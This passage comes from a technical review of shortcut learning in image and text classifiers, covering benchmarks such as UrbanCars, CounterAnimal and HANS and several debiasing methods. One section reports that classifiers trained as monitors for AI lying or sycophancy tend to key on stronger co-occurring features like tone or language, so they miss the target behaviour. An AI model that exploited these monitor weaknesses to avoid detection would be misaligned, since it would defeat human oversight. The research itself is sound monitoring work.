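4. Add the log-odds from shape and colour, and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency so that it counts only once.

The method estimates $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, the accuracy of the soft labels in each class, from the shape classifier's probabilities. Both are 0.625 here, so the corrected value for red is $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$. Red now contributes −2.20 to the log-odds of label 1 and outweighs the shape.

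The method works because the shape classifier's errors are unrelated to colour within each class, so they pull the estimate towards 50% but not past it. With enough unlabelled data, even a weak shape classifier will do. Accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled test data.

Stable Feature Boosting also did well on synthetic data where the two features were not independent within each class. The paper attributes this either to the dependence being weak at test time or to the independence assumption being stricter than necessary. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the adaptation added only 2 to 3 points. It had no clear benefit on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images.

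Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, reach the same goal with cue labels in the training data instead of several environments. They train a network to predict the group, meaning the label and the cue together, with an adjustment that discourages it from using one to guess the other. They then calibrate the network. At test time, they assume that images within each group look the same as before and that only the groups' shares $p(y,z)$ have changed:

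$$p_{\text{test}}(y, z \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{train}}(y, z \mid x)\; \frac{p_{\text{test}}(y, z)}{p_{\text{train}}(y, z)}$$

An iterative procedure estimates the new shares from unlabelled images. It starts with the training shares, uses the formula to compute each image's group probabilities, averages them over all images, and repeats with the new shares. With the original numbers, red images with label 1 fall from about 42.5% of the training data to 5% of the test data, while red images with label 0 rise from 7.5% to 45%. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of label 0 on a red image by 51.

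Sun and colleagues varied the test correlation on their own version of Colored MNIST and on the CheXpert radiographs. ERM got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while invariant methods stayed level. The adapted models outperformed the invariant ones when the correlation was strong in either direction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using a feature such as a patient's demographic group in this way may be objectionable or forbidden, even if it raises accuracy.

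Both methods need a batch of test images in which the cue has a consistent meaning. If half the images came from an environment where colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and half from one where it did so 10% of the time, colour would be correct for half the batch. Both methods would then use only the shape.

Many test-time adaptation methods adjust some of the network's parameters, typically in its normalization layers, to make its predictions on the test data more confident. They use neither a stable classifier nor cue labels. High confidence is not a reliable sign that the network is using a reversed cue correctly, because it can be just as confident when it follows the colour in the wrong direction.

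Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, found that confidence is also unreliable on blurred ImageNet photographs. They ran one such method with five random seeds, adapting to one image at a time. The final entropy, a measure of how unsure the predictions are, stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. They propose adapting several copies of the network while pushing them apart, then combining their predictions, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points across their main tests. This makes the result less dependent on chance, but the objective still does not favour copies that follow the shape over copies that follow the colour.

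## UrbanCars: two cues at once

Colored MNIST has one spurious cue, as do Waterbirds and CelebA in their usual setups, but ordinary photographs contain many. Li and colleagues, who also made ImageNet-W, built UrbanCars to test how correcting for one cue affects a model's reliance on a second.

The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickups and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with a smaller object beside it. Both the background and the object are either urban, such as an alley or a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of pictures, independently within each class, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures.

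| Cues | Share of training set | Pictures per car type | Accuracy with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the car | 90.25% | 3,610 | 99.2% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the last row, so it is a poor guide to which cue a network relies on. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each equal to the ID accuracy minus the accuracy in one of the last three rows. For a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, the ID accuracy is 97.6%, the background gap is 15.3 points, the object gap is 11.2 and the combined gap is 69.2.

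The combined gap is far larger than the sum of the other two. The log-odds calculation from the stamp example may explain why. A cue that is right 95% of the time adds $\ln 19 = 2.94$ to the log-odds of the class it indicates. If only one cue is wrong, the other cancels it and the prediction depends on the car. If both are wrong, they subtract 5.89 from the log-odds of the correct class, which can outweigh the evidence from the car.

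### Correcting for one cue

Li and colleagues gave several methods labels for either both cues or only one. A negative gap in the table means that accuracy was higher than the ID accuracy.

| Method | Cues labelled | ID accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
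| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

Group DRO reduced the background gap to 4.2 points when it had only the background labels, but the object gap grew to 26.9 points, more than twice ERM's. With only the object labels, the background gap doubled relative to ERM's. Li and colleagues call this pattern, in which reducing one gap widens the other, a Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

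Labels for both cues solve this problem, but the smallest groups then have only ten pictures each. Subsampling every group to that size leaves 80 pictures in total, and ID accuracy drops to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as stronger reliance on the other cue, but the object gap can also widen because the network loses help from the background, even if it relies on the object no more than before. With backgrounds balanced by subsampling, the network classified 56.2% of the cars correctly when only the object was misleading and 56.8% when both cues were, so it had nearly stopped using the background. For ERM tuned with the same labels, these accuracies were 86.5% and 29.3%. Matching backgrounds had helped ERM classify cars beside misleading objects, and subsampling removed that help.

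### Methods that infer the groups

On UrbanCars, JTT, EIIL and LfF mainly corrected for whichever cue their first or biased network was using.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
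| EIIL, first network trained for 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, first network trained for 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which ERM learns the cues. They compared its predictions on a balanced validation set with the car type that each feature indicated. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time, the object 60.6% and the car itself only 55.2%. The first network therefore erred mainly on images with misleading backgrounds, which JTT upweighted. After two epochs, the first network relied less on the background and more on the object. A second network trained from those errors did better on images with misleading objects and worse on images with misleading backgrounds.

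The explanation fits the first epoch better than the second. By the second epoch, the answers matched the background and the object roughly 71% of the time each, which does not explain why the corrections favoured the object so strongly.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues propose a method of their own, Last Layer Ensemble, which needs to know the types of cue but not their values in individual pictures:

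1. For each type of cue, choose an alteration that breaks its link with the label. On UrbanCars, one alteration swaps backgrounds between the two car types and another swaps objects.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture and one on unaltered pictures. All of them use the same features.
3. Train another classifier on those features to recognize which alteration a picture has.
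4. At test time, combine the last layers' scores, giving more weight to the layers whose alteration the classifier considers more likely.

The layers are separate because the alterations can interfere with one another. For example, changing an ImageNet photograph's texture can make a watermark more noticeable.

On UrbanCars, the background gap fell to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the combined gap to 5.9, with an ID accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, the method used alterations for watermarks, textures and backgrounds, and reduced the accuracy drop caused by an added watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points. A single last layer trained on all the alterations reduced this drop nearly as much, to 6.7 points, but did worse on changed textures and backgrounds. When the ensemble averaged its layers equally, without the classifier from step 3, the watermark still lowered accuracy by 17.8 points.

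Someone has to know the cues in advance and be able to alter them. Altering them was easy on UrbanCars because the dataset includes masks of the cars and objects. Li and colleagues think some prior knowledge of the cues is unavoidable, and cite the argument in *ZIN* that training data alone cannot separate cues from core features.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, propose a method meant to work without naming the cues. They first train a transformer with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. A second transformer then learns to imitate the first's outputs and attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the input), while random positions are hidden from its own attention. The paper reports better OOD accuracy on text and images. Hiding random positions probably works best against small cues, since a background fills so much of the picture that part of it would remain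 visible.

### When covering one cue harms a group

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows when correcting for one cue lowers accuracy in a particular group. It analyzes linear classifiers whose core feature and cues each agree or disagree with the label, independently within each class. An edit randomizes one cue and leaves the rest of the input unchanged, as a background swap does, and a cue is "covered" if training uses such edits for it. In this setting, a classifier trained only on edited inputs gives the covered cues zero weight.

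Each feature has a strength $s$. For logistic regression with unlimited data, this is the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of a feature that is right with probability $p$. For a max-margin classifier trained on data without exceptions, it is the square of the feature's size. Both cases follow the same rule. If the core feature points to the right label, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that agree}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that mislead}}} s_j,$$

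and the classifier is right only if $M > 0$.

Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5, measured in log-odds. Features with these strengths predict the correct label 73%, 88% and 82% of the time. The table gives the margin in each group.

| Covered cues | Both agree | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
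| Background | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Object | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without edits, the classifier gets three of the four groups right. Covering the background leaves only two right, because cars beside a misleading object lose the 2 points that a matching background added. The object's strength stays at 1.5 throughout. The last two groups now have the same margin, much like the nearly equal accuracies after subsampling.

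Yet the worst group's margin has improved. The lowest margin is always in the group where every uncovered cue points to the wrong label, and it equals the core's strength minus the combined strength of those cues. Covering another cue means subtracting one less strength, so the lowest margin can only rise, here from −2.5 to −0.5 and then to 1. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls, although in this example it stays at 0% until both cues are covered. A group goes from right to wrong only if the newly covered cue agreed with the label there and was at least as strong as the group's previous margin.

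Covering one cue is sometimes enough. If the car had a strength of 1.8, it would outweigh the object's 1.5, so covering the background alone would make all four groups correct. Covering only the object would still leave errors, because the background's strength of 2 is greater than the car's.

Alavi tested the rule on deep networks that had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph had four added cues, such as a coloured tint and a border, and each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% with no coverage to 70.9% with full coverage, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Of the groups whose accuracy changed significantly when one more cue was covered, 97.6% changed in the predicted direction.

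Contrary to one prediction, groups in which every misleading cue was already covered lost 8.5 points on average instead of staying the same. The rule assumes that the core feature points to the right label, but the network often misidentified the animal in these small photographs and relied on the remaining cues.

A two-cue version of Waterbirds showed the same trade-off in more realistic pictures. The background matched the bird 95% of the time, and a photo agency's watermark matched it 90% of the time. Covering the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering the watermark too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

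### Edits that silently change the label

These results assume that an edit never changes the object itself. If an image editor replaces the background behind a van but also turns the van into a sedan, the label "country" becomes wrong. The mislabelled picture enters the training set if the automatic check misses the change.

A single such picture can make a max-margin classifier fail on a whole group of images. Suppose the training data include misleading backgrounds but no misleading objects, so the object always matches the label. The faulty edit shows a sedan beside a cow, labelled "country". Real sedans beside cows are urban cars, and they are in the group the method is supposed to protect. A classifier that ignores the background and fits the faulty picture must get all of them wrong. In one of Alavi's simulations, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to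 zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights made the classifier less fragile. The theorem no longer applies if even one genuine training example has a misleading object.

Logistic regression tolerates some errors. If the core feature is right with probability $p$ and the uncovered cues have a total strength of $R$, all groups stay correct as long as the share of faulty edits is below

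$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

For the car with a strength of 1.8, $p$ is 0.858. The limit is 5.7% with only the background covered and 50% with both cues covered.

On the two-cue Waterbirds, 5% faulty edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered, although the formula had given a limit of 10%. The formula assumes that the classes are equally common, but waterbirds are much rarer than landbirds. Alavi derived a version that accounts for this, which gives a limit of 3%, only after the first prediction had failed.

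### PEEL with exact and generated edits

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn), uses no group labels:

1. Train a network with ERM and list edits that might change a cue.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images and measure how far the network's scores move. Keep the edits that move them significantly more than harmless changes such as a horizontal flip.
3. Audit a sample of each remaining edit and discard any type that may change the label too often.
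4. Retrain the network on edited images, and repeat until no new edit passes step 2.

PEEL measures changes in scores because a cue can affect the score without changing the answer. With eight cues in the cat-and-dog pictures, altering one rarely changed the answer because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. A test based on changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while PEEL's test found all eight.

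A second version chooses its edits automatically. It uses captions and image-text scores to compare images the network gets wrong or nearly wrong with those it classifies most confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, and a text-guided image editor then makes the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes two versions of Spawrious, which pair dog breeds with backgrounds in different ways.

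| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

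With exact edits, PEEL nearly closed all three gaps on UrbanCars, leaving a background gap of 0.5 points, an object gap of 2.1 and a combined gap of −0.5. Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse, even though they had labels for both cues. But exact edits require the separate layers used to assemble the pictures, and ordinary photographs don't have them.

Generated edits also raised UrbanCars accuracy far above ERM's, though the result ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across three runs. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. The main problem was that only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, so most left that cue unchanged. On CelebA, the method failed to produce a usable edit for gender. ShortcutProbe, which retrains the last layer using class labels but no group labels, did better than generated edits on the first three datasets and worse on Spawrious.

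### Does scale remove the problem?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, as CLIP does, and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images by matching them with text descriptions, without training on the benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relation.

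| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet and CelebA but not on UrbanCars. These models also differed in ways other than size, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 further comparisons in which only the size of the image network varied. On average, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

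On UrbanCars, accuracy rose with model size in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the average does not show that size is harmful. Some changes were large. In one family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the model grew. With 125 test pictures in a group, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance in the test set cannot explain changes this large.

The text descriptions may explain some of the errors. Sarridis and colleagues described country cars as trucks, jeeps and pickups, but the class also contains minivans, so a model could misclassify minivans whatever the background. With a different set of prompt templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19, still much lower than for the other two benchmarks.

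Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, measured the effect of context more directly by cutting out one object and classifying it on a grey background. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 87.2% to 95.2% when the method chose the object without using the true label. It reached 100% when the method chose the object that best supported the true label, but that choice leaks information about the label. Models trained on the same OpenAI data averaged only 48.7% in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, another sign that results depend heavily on the test procedure.

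Training data may matter more than model size, but the evidence is mixed. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for a collection of 2.5 billion pairs that Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point difference to filtering alone, but the averages also cover different model designs. CommonPool and DataComp each contain about a billion pairs from the same source, and only DataComp is filtered, yet models trained on either collection averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, DataComp did much better, with 81.1% against 52.7%.

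### CounterAnimal

UrbanCars pictures are artificial, and their cues were not chosen for models trained on web data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal from real photographs to find cues that CLIP had learned. They sorted photographs of each animal by background and tested one CLIP model on them. For each of 45 animals, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the easy set and the one with the lowest as the hard set. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

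| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Hard error rate ÷ easy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
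| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on filtered data, but five times as much LAION data made little difference. The last column hardly changes, however. The better models made fewer mistakes on both sets, by roughly the same proportion, so a smaller drop may reflect better recognition of animals rather than less use of backgrounds. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold after they adjust for accuracy on the easy set.

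They also found that ImageNet models had smaller drops than CLIP models and concluded that the ImageNet models were more robust to these cues. The hard set favours that result because it was built by selecting photographs on which a CLIP model did badly.

Selecting photographs by accuracy can also pick out ones that are hard for other reasons. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the background with grey and cropped the picture to the animal, the drop for one CLIP model shrank from 15.0 points to between 8.5 and 8.8, so more than half of it remained.

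Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to backgrounds. They hid different regions of each photograph from a CLIP model to find which ones supported its answer. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background was the main support for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. By this count, background errors explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. The count is probably too low, because a background can change the model's choice between two similar animals even when the animal provides most of the support.

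When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, though flaws in the edited images may explain some of it. *From What to How* (2025) finds that larger CLIP models are better at telling real examples of a class from images that contain only the misleading cue, including some from Spurious ImageNet.

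## Text: misleading words, confounded monitors and irrelevant sentences

A cue in text, such as "not", is often part of what the sentence means, so deleting it can change the correct label. In a photograph, by contrast, the background and the animal occupy different pixels, so a researcher can replace one and keep the other.

### Negation and word overlap

Each example in natural language inference pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which the premise may entail, contradict or leave open. For two standard training sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced several cues to the workers' habits. For example, the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "no" and "never" came to indicate contradiction.

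They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task requires the premises too, but the classifier still got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. They then split the test sets into "easy" examples, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, a strong model at the time, scored 87.6% on the easy part of MultiNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. No single word explains the gap, since none of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 8% of MultiNLI's contradictions.

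The other well-known cue is word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) distinguish three versions of this rule and count how often each holds in MultiNLI's training data. The example sentences in the table below are invented. The first row's counts include those of the other two rows.

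| Rule: the premise entails… | Where it fails | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The nurse thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the nurse | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | The pilot near the nurse sang → The nurse sang | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete clause inside it | If the nurse sang, the pilot left → The nurse sang | 1,004 | 58 |

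Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a state-of-the-art pretrained language model. All four were nearly perfect on most of the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object had swapped places. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample and did almost equally well on both halves, so people do not seem to follow these rules.

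Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data fixed most of these errors, but it could also create a new spurious cue. In one run, McCoy and colleagues included passive premises only when they didn't entail the hypothesis. BERT then misclassified every passive premise that did entail its hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

### Fitting the residual of a biased model

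He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed a correction that needs a rough idea of the cue but no group labels:

1. Train a deliberately biased model $p_b$ that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis or the overlapping words.
2. Keep $p_b$ fixed and train the main model $p_d$ so that the two together fit the labels:

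$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_b(y \mid x_{\text{cue}})\; p_d(y \mid x)$$

3. At test time, use $p_d$ alone.

Multiplying the biased model's and main model's probabilities adds their log-odds, just as the log-odds from the core feature and the stamp add in the worked example. The biased model already supplies the cue's log-odds, so the main model gains little by learning the cue.

Suppose $p_b$ gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 whenever it sees "not", and each other label 0.1, while the untrained main model gives every label 1/3. Multiplying the two distributions and normalizing gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the correct label's score has a magnitude of one minus that label's probability. This is 0.2 for a contradiction with "not" and 0.9 for an entailment with "not", whereas under ERM it would be 0.67 for both. The entailment example, which goes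 against the usual pattern, therefore gets 4.5 times as much weight as the contradiction.

The table gives results for BERT. The HANS columns show the F1 score for "non-entailment", which combines how many of the non-entailment pairs the model finds with how often its "non-entailment" answers are right.

| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, any words | HANS, run of words | HANS, clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
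| ERM | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Residual of a hypothesis-only model | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Residual of a bag-of-words model | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Residual of handcrafted overlap and negation features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Dropping what the handcrafted model gets right | 51.7% | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The last row's high HANS score is misleading, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 66.7. Residual fitting did improve BERT, and the handcrafted features, which describe the overlap cue most closely, gave the best average.

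But a hypothesis-only model cannot detect overlap, and fitting its residual still raised the first HANS score from 7.8 to 79.8. Longer training may explain part of that gain, since He et al. trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four. A later talk by He, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), reports that accuracy on HANS keeps rising after accuracy on MultiNLI levels off, and that pretrained models with longer fine-tuning outperformed the debiasing method.

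Residual fitting helped much less when the test added the cue. One stress test appends a phrase like "false is not true", which adds a negation word without changing the label. BERT's F1 score for entailment was 2.4 with ERM and between 4.3 and 17.9 with residual fitting. He and colleagues suspect that the odd phrase also disturbs models in other ways, because the handcrafted classifier, which uses negation as a feature, lost little accuracy on this test.

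HANS may also exaggerate the problem. A talk by He compares it with natural high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. On HANS, BERT scored 99.2% on entailments and 12.9% on non-entailments, a gap of 86 points. On the natural pairs, it scored 96.4% and 82.5%, a gap of 14 points. Some of the failures on HANS therefore probably come from unfamiliar sentence structures. However, the natural pairs may be too easy, because they can contain other cues. For example, about half of MultiNLI's 261 exceptions to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis.

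Larger pretrained models did better on HANS, with accuracy rising from 49.1% for a model without pretraining to 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. According to the talk, this is because pretrained models generalize better from the few exceptions in the training data. When the researchers removed those exceptions, the models no longer generalized to HANS.

### When two features always coincide

Residual fitting cannot work if the cue accompanies the label in every training example, because the biased model is then always right and the main model has nothing left to learn. Developers can end up with such data when they train monitors, which are classifiers that detect behaviour such as deception in an AI system's output. If every example of sycophancy they collect comes from a conversation in which the user was seeking validation, the monitor may learn to recognize those users and miss sycophancy towards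 anyone else.

A set of experiments from 2026 measured which of two features a language model learns when either one separates the training classes. In one experiment, all the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose, and the model learned to tell the two classes apart. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted the passages by language.

They repeated this with 37 features, each with two values. Some features were stylistic, such as formality or emotional tone, some were mechanical, such as capital letters or a planted word, and others were behavioural, including lying, sycophancy and refusal. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations of their values. They trained each of these pairs in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests.

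A language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked their labels. The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as the classifier. They either fine-tuned the whole model to answer with one of two letters, or left it unchanged and used a probe, a linear classifier trained on its internal activations.

To score a contest, they averaged the log-odds in favour of feature $A$ over the two kinds of passage absent from training. If Spanish prose went with Spanish code by 6 and English code went with English prose by 4 (invented figures), language would win by 5. Each feature then got a single rating $s$, such that

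$$\text{margin}(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B,$$

much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. To check the ratings, the researchers refitted them without one pair at a time and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with four other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |
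| Average shift when the losing feature is exaggerated | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, every sentence in a flat-toned passage was false, but the classifier still put the passage in the unemotional class, with log-odds of 5.6.

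This is a problem for monitors, because they would usually rely on whatever happens to accompany the feature they are meant to detect. The sycophancy example remains untested, since "seeks validation" was not among the 37 features. Model size also matters, because a model with 1.7 billion parameters may often lack the information needed to identify a claim as false. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features grew stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, and harmfulness grew the most.

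### Naming the intended feature

Developers can also tell the model which feature they mean. The researchers added a description of one feature to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, fine-tuned models then relied more on the named feature. They relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named, since that reliance had little room to grow. With the larger model, naming the feature worked well even when the feature was lying. Naming a feature hardly changed the probe's results.

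Geometry explains much of the difference. Suppose that feature $A$ shifts a passage's average activation by $+a$ or $-a$, and feature $B$ by $+b$ or $-b$. The training classes then lie at $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$, and a simple probe measures position along the line between them. A passage in which the features disagree lies at $a-b$, and its score is

$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

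The probe therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. A prompt that names the other feature helps only if it changes how the model represents the passage, and the prompt barely changed that representation. The researchers therefore consider fine-tuning easier to steer than a probe when developers cannot remove a correlation from the data.

Adding counterexamples also helped, and the benefit depended on their number, not their share of the training set. Adding one whole missing combination, labelled by the weaker feature, was enough to get the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. This approach failed systematically when the stronger feature's lead exceeded about 12.7, and most of these failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

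A single strength rating for each feature does not fully predict what a model learns. For a few pairs of features, which one the model learned depended on which of their values appeared together. For example, it learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input.

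The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The broad ordering is the most reliable result, because it reappeared with other models, answer formats and training objectives.

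### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Language models often work on text that includes information irrelevant to the question. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested the effect of this with GSM-IC. They took 100 school arithmetic problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as one giving the distance a neighbour travels to the bus stop. They varied the added sentence's topic, names and numbers, and tested a sample of 4,000 versions. The table shows results for Codex, an OpenAI model. Step-by-step prompts include a worked solution, and in decomposition, that solution first splits the problem into smaller questions.

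| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | All versions of a problem right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| …with an irrelevant sentence in the worked example | – | 76.8% | 14% |
| …with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | – | 77.8% | 15% |
| …taking the majority of 20 answers | 96% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Decomposition | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| …taking the majority of 20 answers | 99% | 93.4% | 45% |

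The last column is a strict measure because each problem has about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 98% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only 45% of the problems. The 95% in the first row overstates accuracy on such problems in general, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompts had solved. On a general set, the same prompt scored about 60%. Any change of wording might have lowered accuracy on problems chosen this way, and testing a harmless rewording would have shown by how much.

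With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Names related to those in the problem and numbers of a similar size also made the problem harder, though the effect was smaller.

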